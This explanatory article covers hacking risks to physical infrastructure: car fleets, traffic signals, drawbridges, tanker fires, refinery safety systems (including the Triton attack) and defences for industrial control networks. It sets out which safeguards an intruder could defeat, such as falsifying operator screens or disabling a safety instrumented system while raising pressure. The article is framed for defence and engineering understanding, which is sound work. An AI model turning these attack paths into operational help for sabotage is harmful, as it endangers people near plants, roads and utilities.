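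These rules don't fix the cars already on the road, and the average American car is nearly 13 years old. Many older cars lost their built-in connections when US carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022, which can make them harder to attack from a distance. But an owner can make an old truck reachable again by plugging in a cheap logging device.

### Could someone command a whole fleet at once?

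Somebody has already taken over cars from a distance on a small scale, using simple commands. In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to get into a website for disabling the cars of customers who missed payments. More than 100 cars wouldn't start, or honked until their owners disconnected the batteries. The system couldn't stop a car that was already running, and nobody crashed.

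A maker's own access usually goes further. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong could remotely access its software updates and its battery and power controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus but couldn't drive it. That October, a faulty update from Jeep made some hybrid Wranglers lose power while people were driving them. An attacker who got control of the update system and its signing key could do the same thing on purpose.

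An attacker could plausibly switch off many vehicles of one make, including some in motion. This would be dangerous on a highway and could block a city's roads. Makers often send an update to a small group of vehicles first, which limits the damage if someone notices the problem in time. A delayed command hidden in an update that seems to work would get past that check.

Making the same vehicles steer into something is much harder. The attacker would need to control the steering at speed, and would also need software that tracked each vehicle's position and a way to override the drivers or the driving computers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on even two cars at once. In a fleet of mixed makes, the attacker would have to do separate work for each make, unless all the vehicles used the same add-on device and the attacker only wanted to slow or stop them.

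People have occasionally suspected hackers of deliberately causing a crash. When the journalist Michael Hastings died in a single-car crash in Los Angeles in 2013, Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, said the crash was consistent with a cyberattack on the car. The coroner ruled it an accident, and no evidence of hacking has appeared. Investigators could miss such an attack, because most crash recorders log the car's speed and whether the brakes were on, but not which computer sent the commands that controlled them.

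## Could traffic signals, a drawbridge and a tanker be turned into a disaster?

An intruder could jam a city's traffic by tampering with its signals, and could perhaps open a drawbridge with somebody on it. Making cars collide at a junction or raising a bridge under moving traffic would be much harder, because both kinds of equipment have safeguards to prevent it. Tanker fires have brought down American highway overpasses several times, and none of those fires involved hacking.

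### The signals

In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues described what they believed was the first public security test of a working traffic-signal network. A Michigan road agency, which they agreed not to name, ran just under a hundred signals and let them experiment at a real intersection. The signals exchanged data by radio, with no encryption and with the manufacturers' default passwords. The team connected to a radio more than half a mile away and used it to reach a controller at another intersection. Anyone who got in at one point could send commands to every intersection on the network.

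The team could change the lights on command. An intruder could also freeze them, turn them all red, shorten the green phases, or get a run of green lights along a chosen route.

The team couldn't give crossing traffic green lights at the same time. A separate device in the roadside cabinet, called a malfunction management unit, monitors the controller's outputs. Engineers set which lights may be on together by wiring those lights together on a circuit board. If the controller turns on any other combination, or makes a yellow or red light too short, the unit overrides it and sets the lights blinking. At the test intersection, they blinked yellow for the main road and red for the side road. Commands sent over the network can't change the wiring, so an attacker would have to open the cabinet, in full view of the road, to change it.

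The unit prevents the worst crashes but not traffic jams, which can also do harm, for example by delaying an ambulance. After it activates, a technician has to reset it at the cabinet, and Ghena and colleagues point out that an attacker could disable intersections faster than technicians could repair them. The researchers also thought the protection was partly luck, since the unit's designers had planned for faults rather than hackers. The design was conservative enough to work against both. By contrast, the software in a full-body scanner that the same laboratory had studied could override the electronic safety controls.

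The controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry's accepted standard, which "does not include security". In August 2014 the Federal Highway Administration passed the findings on to transport departments in its *Cyber Security Advisory*, with advice on protecting the link between control centres and signals.

Later researchers have found other ways in but run into similar limits. In 2020 Rik van Duijn and Wesley Neelen, two Dutch security researchers, imitated an app that notifies traffic lights when a cyclist is coming, and got green lights for nonexistent cyclists. In 2024 Andrew Lemon, of the security company Red Threat, found a way around the login on one model of controller. He said an attacker could change the timing of the lights, but that the malfunction management unit would stop anyone from turning them all green. In April 2025 pranksters made crosswalk buttons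 in several Silicon Valley cities play imitations of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's voices, but the prank had no effect on the lights.

### The drawbridge

The signals at a drawbridge are usually part of the bridge. According to Oregon DOT's *Traffic Signal Design Manual*, the state's bridge engineers have historically been responsible for them, and the bridge's own control system switches them on. So an intruder in the city's signal network might not control the lights at the bridge.

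A drawbridge opens in a fixed order. Warning lights flash, the signals turn red, and gates come down across the road. FHWA's *Traffic Control for Movable Bridges* distinguishes warning gates, which mainly signal people to stop, from resistance gates, which some bridges have as a physical barrier. The locks that hold the deck in place release, and the motors start, only after the gates are down. Interlocks, which are rules built into the wiring or software, enforce this order by blocking each step until the previous one is complete.

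Drawbridge equipment varies a great deal. *Movable Bridge Remote Operation Best Practices* (2022) describes a programme at CSX, an American railway, to run its movable bridges from a remote control centre. Some already had nearly new automated controls. On others, staff worked levers, which can't be hacked over a network, and old tractor engines powered the hydraulics. CSX is giving each selected bridge a PLC system with interlocks to prevent it from carrying out steps in the wrong order. This creates a network path to some bridges for the first time, though the interlocks may also be new to some of them.

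According to *Failsafe Control Systems for Heavy Movable Structures* (2017), the usual design principle is that a fault should still let operators shut the equipment down and, more importantly, should never make it start moving. However, interlocks depend on accurate sensors. *Remote Operated Bridges Best Practices and Future Technologies* (2024) explains that the PLC won't move the bridge if it can't determine the state of the brakes, but if a broken switch wrongly signals that the deck is fully down, the PLC may drive the locks while the deck is out of position.

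Operators can also override some of the safeguards. For example, *Traffic Control Devices for Movable Span Bridge Signals*, a standard drawing from Florida's transport department (FDOT), requires a switch that bypasses each timed step in case of a malfunction. The switch helps prevent a bridge from getting stuck open and blocking the road, but using it safely depends on the operator's judgement.

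The Dutch Safety Board's report *Veiligheid van op afstand bediende bruggen* (2019) shows how operating a bridge remotely can go wrong. On the rainy evening of 28 November 2018, an elderly couple walked onto the Prins Bernhard Bridge in Zaandam as an operator in a control centre was about to open it for a barge. The operator was filling in for a colleague who had gone to the toilet. The warning lights normally flash for 40 seconds, but he used a shortcut in the system to cut this to four seconds so that the barge wouldn't have to slow down.

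The barriers closed automatically with the couple between them. The locks released, the system allowed the bridge to open, and the operator gave the command almost at once. By then the couple had been visible on his camera screens for more than a minute. He noticed a shadow only after the deck had begun to rise, and he stopped the deck about a minute into the movement. The couple held on to the railing for nearly two more minutes before they fell. Both were badly hurt, and bystanders pulled the man out of the water.

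The bridge carried out its steps in the right order, and nothing in the report suggests that the machinery failed. The interlocks checked the barriers and the locks, but only the operator checked for people. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Accident at Den Uyl Bridge, Zaandam*, the same thing had happened in the town almost four years earlier, when a remote operator opened another bridge and a woman with a bicycle fell to her death. After the second accident, the municipality maintained that its procedures were good enough. The board answered that expecting operators never to make mistakes was unrealistic. *Object Detection As A Safety Check For Human Factors*, a Delft University of Technology study, considers using software to look for people in the camera images as a second check.

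An on-site operator helps, but isn't a complete safeguard either. In 2022 a woman fell to her death from a drawbridge in West Palm Beach, Florida, after an operator in the bridge's control house raised it.

An intruder who took over the controls in Zaandam could presumably have given the same commands as the operator. The lights, bells and barriers would still have worked, because they were part of the sequence, and most people would have stopped in time. To raise the deck under moving traffic, as in *Maximum Overdrive*, the intruder would also have to defeat the interlocks. That may be possible if they exist only in the PLC's program and the intruder can rewrite it. There is no well-documented case of a hacker doing this to a bridge.

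### The fire in Oakland

At about 3:38 a.m. on Sunday 29 April 2007, a truck carrying 8,600 gallons (32,500 litres) of gasoline crashed and caught fire in the MacArthur Maze, where three interstate highways meet in Oakland, California. Police suspected the driver was driving too fast. He escaped with burns to his face, head and neck, and Claims Journal (2007) reported no other injuries. Firefighters soon saw that the overpass above the truck was sagging. Part of it fell about 17 minutes after the fire started.

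The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the wreckage examined to learn what a severe road fire does to steel, because trucks also carry spent nuclear fuel. According to an NRC leaflet, a second part of the overpass fell after about 37 minutes.

Early news reports put the temperature as high as 1,650 °C, and Claims Journal wrote that the heat had "melted" the upper deck. The NRC's researchers found no melted steel in the girders. They compared the welds and metal grain in samples from the girders with those in pieces they had heated in an oven. The girders closest to the fire had reached between 850 and 1,000 °C, about 500 degrees short of melting.

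Steel fails long before it melts. It bends permanently when layers of its atoms slip past one another, and heat makes them slip more easily. Heat also makes the metal less stiff. European design rules assume that ordinary structural steel keeps its full strength up to about 400 °C, roughly half of it at 600 °C and about a tenth at 800 °C. If the girders get hot enough, they can no longer carry the weight of the road. *Thermal-Structural Analysis of the MacArthur Maze Freeway Collapse* (Wemhoff, Noble and McMichael, 2008) also attributes the collapse to weakened steel, and puts it at about 18 minutes into the fire.

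The collapse affected about 280,000 commuters. The lower road reopened after eight days and the overpass after less than four weeks, helped by a bonus of $200,000 for every day the contractor finished early.

### The fire in Philadelphia

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Combination Vehicle Rollover, Fire, and Interstate 95 Overpass Collapse* (2025) describes a similar accident. At about 6:17 a.m. on Sunday 11 June 2023, a truck carrying 8,500 gallons of gasoline took a curving exit ramp off Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The advisory speed was 25 miles an hour, but the truck was going between 44 and 54. It rolled onto its side, hit a concrete barrier, caught fire and slid under the highway. All four northbound lanes collapsed. The driver died, and nobody else was hurt.

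The NTSB concluded that the driver hadn't been paying attention, possibly because he was tired. He normally worked nights but seems to have switched to daytime hours on his days off. He had also left a hatch on top of the tank open, and video from three earlier stops that night shows it open each time. Federal investigators thought the fire had most likely started when gasoline escaped through that hatch, according to Transport Topics' *Report Details Philadelphia Crash That Destroyed I-95 Bridge*.

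Electronic stability control, a computer system that brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to lose its grip, might have prevented the crash. When the NTSB simulated the same truck with this system, the truck stayed upright at every speed in the estimated range. US rules have required the system on new heavy trucks since August 2019, but this truck was built in 2016. Because the system can apply the brakes without the driver, a hacker might also want access to it.

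The fire did so much damage that investigators couldn't test the steering. They worked out the speed from a warehouse's security camera. The video, the tyre marks and the driver's working hours explain this crash well enough without a hacker. But after an attack, a fire like this could destroy the truck's computers and the evidence in them.

A temporary road opened after 12 days, and the full rebuild took less than a year, according to Glenside Local's *I-95 crash/overpass collapse in 2023 attributed to unsafe speed/driver fatigue*.

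### From a crash to a collapse

The ending of the fictional scene is realistic, because ordinary accidents have already produced it, but it is unusual. A 2007 study for US regulators estimated that roughly 1,300 tank trucks of all kinds roll over each year, and very few of those accidents make a road collapse. A tank may stay closed when it rolls over, and leaked fuel may not ignite.

A fire may also leave the bridge standing. In Philadelphia the southbound lanes stayed up, although inspectors judged them unsafe. In May 2024 a tanker carrying about the same amount of gasoline burned under an overpass in Norwalk, Connecticut. The overpass didn't collapse, but the heat damaged it so badly that the state had it demolished. The highway below reopened within about three days.

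A bridge also takes time to collapse in a fire. In Philadelphia the first fire engine arrived eight minutes after the crash. Police closed the northbound lanes after 14 minutes and the southbound lanes after 22. No other vehicle was caught in the fire or the collapse. This was partly luck, because both fires broke out early on a Sunday, and for the first 14 minutes in Philadelphia drivers had to decide for themselves whether to cross above the smoke.

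An attacker who managed to crash the tanker would have no control over what happened next. The details of the crash would determine whether the fuel caught fire and weakened the steel, and it would be mostly up to the drivers and the police whether anyone was still on the road.

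## What stops a hacked controller from causing an accident?

An intruder who takes over a controller in a well-designed plant still has to get past several safeguards that operate independently of it. A simple example from outside industry is the unit in a traffic-signal cabinet that blocks conflicting green lights. Refineries and chemical plants use many such safeguards, and the branch of engineering that chooses them is called process safety. Its founders were designing for broken valves and tired operators before industrial hacking existed, but most of their safeguards also work against intruders, as long as the intruders can't reach all of them.

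### From the hazard outward

Engineers start with whatever could hurt somebody, such as a flammable gas under pressure, and ask whether the plant needs so much of it, because a smaller tank is safer whatever the software does. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for storing less in a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak".

A hazard study covers the remaining hazards. In the best-known kind, a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), engineers and operators work through the plant's drawings section by section. They ask what would happen if pressure were higher than intended, or if flow were lower or reversed. For each case, they write down the possible causes, the resulting harm and the existing safeguards.

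Suppose the section is a steel vessel, with gas flowing in through one valve and out through another. If the outlet valve sticks shut, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. The table lists typical protection for such a vessel. The pressures in it are invented.

| Layer | What it does | Could an intruder defeat it through a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Holds the pressure at 10 bar | Yes |
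| Alarm and operator | Alarm sounds at 12 bar and the operator closes the inlet | Often, by falsifying the screen |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Closes a separate inlet valve at 14 bar | Only if a network reaches it |
| Relief valve | Opens at 16 bar and sends the gas to a flare | No |
| Containment | Walls, distance and fire crews limit the harm | Mostly no |

The SIS has its own pressure sensor, controller and valve, and it acts without waiting for a person. E&E News, a US energy news service, compares this kind of equipment to a home circuit breaker. Designers usually make a power failure trigger a shutdown also, just as a command would. For example, compressed air may hold the valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the air supply fails.

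A relief valve works without a computer, so a hacker can't send it commands. A spring holds a disc over an opening in the vessel, and when the gas pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and lets gas out. Lecture notes by mniedermaier put relief valves after the SIS in the sequence, along with rupture discs, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure and can't receive commands either.

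### Putting numbers on the layers

Two international standards define how reliable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process plants. Both use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function won't work when it's needed. The figure applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve.

A safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 fails once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed. Each higher level fails a tenth as often, so SIL 2 functions fail once in 100 to 1,000 times and SIL 3 functions once in 1,000 to 10,000. SIL 4, the highest level, is rare in process plants. These ranges apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead.

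Much of the PFD comes from faults that nobody has noticed yet. If a part develops a hidden fault $\lambda$ times a year and staff test it every $T$ years, the fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. This gives a simple approximation:

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A valve that sticks on average once in 50 years and is tested every year has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of $0.02 \times 1 / 2 = 0.01$, or 1 in 100.

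Engineers estimate how often the vessel will burst by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each layer fails. They call this a layer of protection analysis. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe a real plant.

| Case | Initial event, per year | Operator fails | SIS fails | Relief valve fails | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control fault | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One per million years |
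| Attack that blinds the operator, with an isolated SIS | 0.01 | Always | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | One per million years |
| Attack that blinds the operator and disables the SIS | 0.01 | Always | Always | 1 in 100 | One per 10,000 years |

In the second case, the attack is ten times rarer than the fault, but the operator can't help, so attacks cause as many accidents as faults do. Together they cause two accidents per million years on the vessel, a rate most owners could accept. In the third case, the same attack is a hundred times more likely to cause an accident because it also disables the SIS.

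The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An ordinary fault in the controller doesn't affect a separate SIS, so the chance of both failing at once is tiny. But an attacker can disable both, and then the 1 in 100 no longer applies, because it measures how often a valve sticks or a sensor breaks, not how hard the SIS is to hack.

Safety layers can also fail together without an attacker. At BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005, operators overfilled a tower while a badly calibrated sensor showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound. The relief valves opened as designed but discharged into an old vent stack that released liquid into the open air. Vapour from the liquid caught fire and killed 15 people. A hacker who falsified the level would have misled the operators in much the same way.

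The attack frequency is the least reliable number in the table. Engineers can use records from many valves to estimate how often valves stick, but there is no comparable record of attacks on safety systems. An attacker also chooses which plant to attack and when, and can try again if an attack fails.

The relief valve doesn't guarantee safety either. Engineers size it for the cases in the hazard study, which might include a blocked outlet at normal inflow. If the attacker also forces in more gas than usual, the valve may open but be too small. In the third case, every successful attack would then cause an accident, which means one accident per century.

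An accident also becomes more likely if an attacker can repeat the attack with little extra effort. If the attacker disabled the SIS and raised the pressure at 100 identical plants, each relief valve would still work 99 times out of 100, but the chance of at least one failing would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

### The Saudi refinery

In 2017, attackers seem to have been preparing something close to the third case when they put the Triton malware into the safety controllers of a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the refinery as Petro Rabigh, a joint venture founded by Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says that no outside party has identified the company with confidence. According to Hart Energy, the British government has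 said that the refinery was in Saudi Arabia.

By May 2017 the intruders had got through a badly configured firewall into the company's office network. They stole administrators' passwords and entered the plant's network outside working hours. On 29 May they installed a back door on the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

A firewall separated the office network from the plant, but Idaho National Laboratory describes the zone between them as poorly configured. The safety instrumented system (SIS) wasn't isolated either. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* explains that the intruders reached it through the plant's main control system, which was linked to it in some way. Carcano's *TRITON* (2018) says the usual reasons for such links include easier maintenance, convenience and lower cost.

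The controllers, from the Triconex line of the French company Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch. Staff should turn the key to "program" only while changing the controller's program. At this plant, the key was in that position on at least six controllers, and the attackers could overwrite only those. The operators' screens showed alarms about the key position, but under the plant's procedures, operators had to acknowledge these alarms only once a day, so they dismissed them.

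In early June, the intruders installed an early version of the malware. Within minutes, one controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, then took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week, with the intruders still in its network.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August and involved six controllers. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. Each controller runs its program on several processors and checks that they match, and the altered code failed this check. The controllers then stopped the process, as they would for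 any other serious fault. As with the traffic signals in Michigan, a check that engineers had designed for faults also worked against hackers.

This time the company looked further and found strange traffic between its office network and the plant's workstations. Julian Gutmanis, who led a team from Saudi Aramco, according to E&E News, recalled a "state of panic" at the plant. Nobody could rule out an insider or hidden software that would act if the intruders lost their connection.

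The hackers erased traces of Triton but didn't leave. When the company began sending staff login codes by text message, the hackers changed the phone numbers in its contact lists to receive the codes themselves. According to the FBI, they also broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

The refinery was down for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks far too low. Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or roughly $250 million every ten days. Even if it made up most of those sales later, it probably lost more than the laboratory estimates.

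### How close was it to a disaster?

The controllers protected dangerous parts of the plant. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* names two of them, burner management and sulfur recovery. A burner management system cuts off the fuel if a furnace's flame goes out, because unburned gas can build up and explode. Sulfur recovery turns hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill within minutes, into solid sulfur. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulfide, or explosions.

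But disabling an SIS doesn't cause an accident by itself. With the illustrative figures above, a vessel whose SIS has been secretly disabled will burst from ordinary faults once in 10,000 years. An attacker who wants an explosion soon also has to create the dangerous condition. samvartaka (2018), a technical blog, points out that the plant would still have other safeguards and that causing the worst outcomes requires knowledge of the particular plant.

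A commentary published by SANS, the training organisation, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that Triton was probably built to support a second tool, which would use the main control system to push the process into danger. Nobody has publicly reported finding that tool. However, E&E News reports that investigators believed the intruders had also broken into the control system, so they may not have needed special malware to manipulate the process.

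The attackers' aim is also uncertain. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Mandiant, which investigated the attack, had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. Some observers thought the attackers might have been using the plant for practice, since relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving at the time. A deliberate shutdown is the least likely aim. Ralph Langner, the Stuxnet specialist, said in Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* that there are easier ways to shut down a plant than attacking its safety system.

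US prosecutors are more definite. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges in March 2022 against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to make the refinery unsafe while everything appeared normal, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to hack a US company that owned similar refineries. No court has tried him on these allegations.

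The refinery was probably not yet close to a disaster in August 2017. The attackers had a path to the safety controllers and possibly to the main controls, but their malware didn't work reliably, and there is no public evidence that they knew how to cause an explosion. They had time to learn, though, because the first shutdown hadn't exposed them. FireEye, Mandiant's parent company at the time, later found the same group at a second facility. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, says the group was allegedly inside that facility's network for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation.

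### Designing for a deliberate accident

Before Triton, many engineers assumed that hackers couldn't reach their safety systems. Those who thought the systems were "untouchable" now know better, an engineering consultant named Cusimano told Control Global (2019).

The most direct response is to restore the independence that the arithmetic depends on. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and connecting their engineering workstations to nothing else. If other systems need data from a safety system, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting anything back in. The FBI also recommends an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position, and regular checks of the keys.

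Cusimano likes key switches because a person has to walk to the controller and turn one. They only work if staff use them properly, as the Saudi case shows. Even then, if the controller's software reads the key's position and decides what to allow, malware already inside the controller can ignore the key, as Triton could once it was installed.

Other methods change the hazard study to cover hacking. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required owners to assess the security risks to their safety instrumented systems (SIS), but it doesn't specify how. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), by Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone, describes one way. Reviewers take an existing process hazard analysis (PHA) and ask, for each accident, whether a hacker could both cause it and defeat every safeguard against it. If so, and if the accident would be serious, they recommend a safeguard that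 can't be reached through a network, or stronger security for the equipment.

The vessel in the example would pass this review because it has a relief valve. The method is fairly quick because reviewers can stop at the first safeguard that a hacker can't defeat. But they rely on the original hazard study, so they miss whatever it left out. Hazard studies mostly consider one failure at a time, but an attacker could block the outlet and force in extra gas at once, so reviewers have to check whether the relief valve is large enough to handle both.

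Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test damaged a generator, developed a broader method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021), by Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman, explains the method. Engineers using CCE assume that a skilled attacker will get in, so they don't have to estimate how often attacks succeed.

The work has four phases. Managers and engineers first pick the few events that would do the organisation the most harm. They then collect everything relevant to those events, including drawings, suppliers' contracts and access lists. Next they plan each attack as an enemy would, and work out what the enemy would need to know and reach. Finally they look for a step that every version of the attack depends on, and change the plant so that step no longer works.

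For the vessel, such a team might find that the attack works only if the inlet can let in more gas than the relief valve can release. A steel plate with a small hole, bolted into the inlet pipe, would permanently keep the flow below that limit. The attacker could still open the inlet valve, but the vessel wouldn't burst as long as the relief valve worked.

Cyber-informed engineering applies the same thinking from the start of a design, when changes are cheapest. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Its advocates want the engineers who choose pumps and pipes to consider sabotage, instead of leaving it to the security team after construction. At a water plant, for example, they could feed the dosing pump from a small tank that staff refill each day. Somebody who raised the caustic setting a hundredfold, as the sheriff in Oldsmar described, could then release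 only what was in the small tank.

### What the safeguards cost

Software replaced many mechanical safeguards for good reasons. Older steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt that flies outward and cuts off the steam if the shaft spins too fast. No hacker can disable the bolt remotely. But to test it fully, staff have to run the turbine too fast, so many owners have replaced it with electronic sensors that they can test at normal speed. An electronic system can also report some of its own faults, whereas a stuck bolt stays hidden until the next test.

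If a safety instrumented system is isolated, engineers have to go to the plant to change a setting, the manufacturer can't diagnose faults remotely, and the owner may have to buy a second set of sensors. Relief valves need regular inspection, sometimes with the plant shut down, and each one needs somewhere safe to discharge. An existing plant may not have room for a bigger flare. Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering takes a lot of time from experienced engineers, and plants usually have too few of them. It also concentrates on a handful of disasters, so it leaves smaller incidents to ordinary security.

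Most of these safeguards also do little against slow damage. A relief valve responds to pressure, so it would not have stopped Stuxnet from changing the centrifuges' speed. An intruder can ruin a batch of medicine or wear out a pump while every reading stays within its safety limits.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) protects people by stopping the process, so an attacker who only wants an outage can try to trigger it. The Saudi refinery shut down twice, for about 17 days in all, though no one intended it to. For a refinery, a shutdown means lost sales, but a heating plant that stops safely in January still leaves its customers without heat. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, generators disconnected to protect their equipment, which made the outage worse.

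Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) can address outages if the owner includes them in the events to prevent. A utility might decide that losing a large transformer for a year is as unacceptable as an explosion, and buy a spare or add a protective relay that isn't connected to any network. A review that looks only for accidents could miss outages, because a city may lose power without any equipment being damaged or any safety rule being broken.

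## How do operators keep attackers out and recover when they get in?

The simplest defence is to make controllers unreachable from the public internet, but many operators haven't done this. In July 2026, attackers hit more than 100 exposed systems at American water utilities, as Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*. Most were programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and many were connected to the internet through a cellular modem with no firewall.

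### Are industrial systems "air-gapped"?

An air-gapped network has no connection to any other network. Some plants have air-gapped networks, but industry in general does not. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz did, although Stuxnet still got in with help from somebody who could enter the building.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 internet addresses worldwide that offered industrial control services in early 2026, up roughly 4 per cent from 2024 (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). More than 40,000 were in the United States. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, used a different selection of industrial protocols and found around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025.

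Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, compared several counts of one manufacturer's equipment in the United States. Censys had found 2,945 hosts at the end of July, while his company, Flare, found 1,610. Neither figure is the number of controllers. One site often has several addresses, so he grouped neighbouring ones, which reduced a sample of 434 hosts to 285 probable sites. About a third of the hosts were modems with a controller behind them. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and 42 of these gave the same fake serial number.

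Other errors make the counts too low. Many devices drop off the network and come back, so Flare found 1,512 controllers in a single snapshot but 2,810 over a month. Scans also miss some old controllers that use a different protocol. Cheek estimates with moderate confidence that 1,600 to 2,100 American sites with that manufacturer's controllers are reachable at any moment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) adds that scanners can mistake a real device for a honeypot as well as the reverse.

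A scan also can't show whether a controller runs a town's only pump or the heating in a greenhouse. Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so the counts don't give the share that is exposed. The counts disprove the claim that all industrial systems are isolated, but most systems may still be isolated.

People who find an exposed device can't always warn its owner. About 70 per cent of the hosts Censys found were on consumer or mobile networks. For those hosts, the public records usually name the phone company, which has no authority over equipment such as pumps.

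### From the internet to the controller

A waterworks' first defence against an intruder who wants to stop a pump is at the edge of its network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends that equipment inside the plant start every connection. The plant then accepts no connections from outside, so someone scanning the internet gets no response from it.

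This works only if the owner knows about every connection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned on 30 July that staff, vendors or system integrators (the contractors who install control systems) may have added cellular modems without documenting them. It told even well-run utilities to check for them.

Staff and suppliers still need remote access, so the next barrier is the login. The NCSC calls for removing all default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity that resists phishing. A hardware key can provide this because it responds only to the genuine login page, so an employee can't be tricked into passing on a code. The Saudi refinery sent its codes by text message, and the intruders redirected them to their own phones.

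Suppliers are a particular problem because a utility can't supervise their computers. If a contractor logs in to a network with no internal divisions, the contractor's laptop can reach every device on it, and so can anyone who has taken over the laptop. NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the contractor connects to a well-protected computer in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the plant and the outside. That computer relays the session to the equipment that needs work and keeps a record. The utility can open the connection for an appointment and close it afterwards.

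Segmentation, the division of a network into parts, limits where intruders can go once they get past the login. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and permits traffic between them only along defined paths, called conduits. In a strict design, a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. Some firewalls can also interpret industrial commands, so they can let the office see a tank's level but block commands to change it. In the December 2025 attack in Poland, the attackers benefited from a private mobile network in which every device could reach every other.

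If information only needs to leave the plant, the owner can install a data diode, a one-way gateway whose hardware can't carry traffic back. The plant sends a copy of its readings to a database in the buffer network, where office staff can consult it. A diode doesn't allow remote repairs, though. The NCSC warns against getting around this by installing a second diode in the opposite direction, because the plant would again be processing data from outside.

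Monitoring is meant to catch intruders who get past all of this. Industrial traffic is repetitive, so an unusual command stands out more than it would on an office network. But operators sometimes turn off alerts during maintenance, and an intruder can use that period to hide. Staff also have to respond to what monitoring detects. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports that CISA's testers recently broke into two organisations. One failed to detect or contain the testers, while the other quickly isolated the first computers they had taken over and later spotted them at the gateway to its industrial network.

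As a last obstacle, many PLCs have a key switch like the Saudi refinery's, or a software equivalent, whose "run" position blocks changes to the control program. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alert *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) lists setting the switch to "run" as one of only three immediate steps. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) adds that staff should check the program first, because the switch also locks in any change an attacker has already made. The switch generally doesn't block ordinary commands from the operators' screens, which were all the attackers in western Ukraine needed in 2015.

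None of these defences is reliable alone. Stouffer and colleagues treat network security as one of five layers, alongside management, physical security, hardware and software. A plant with 20-year-old controllers may have to rely mostly on network security, because the controllers can't protect themselves.

### Getting the process back

Once operators know an attacker is inside, they usually have to cut connections before they repair anything. If the plant's network is segmented, they can cut off one compromised supplier and leave the rest connected instead of disconnecting from everything, and a data diode can keep sending readings out.

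In May 2026 CISA started CI Fortify, a programme that asks operators of vital services to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Guidance that CISA (2026) published with its Australian counterpart in July recommends physical separation over blocking traffic in software. Isolation is difficult because recovery may itself depend on the office network, or on a licensing server that the plant can no longer reach, as the law firm Crowell points out in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

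Meanwhile, people can run some equipment by hand, as workers did with the pump in Braham, Minnesota. The FBI and EPA want utilities to practise this regularly. Manual operation takes a lot of staff, and in Maroochy the workers couldn't keep up with the sewage. If a water system loses pressure before workers get the pumps running again, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and residents may have to boil their water even after the pumps restart. Some processes are too fast to control by hand, such as a gas turbine that needs adjusting many times a second.

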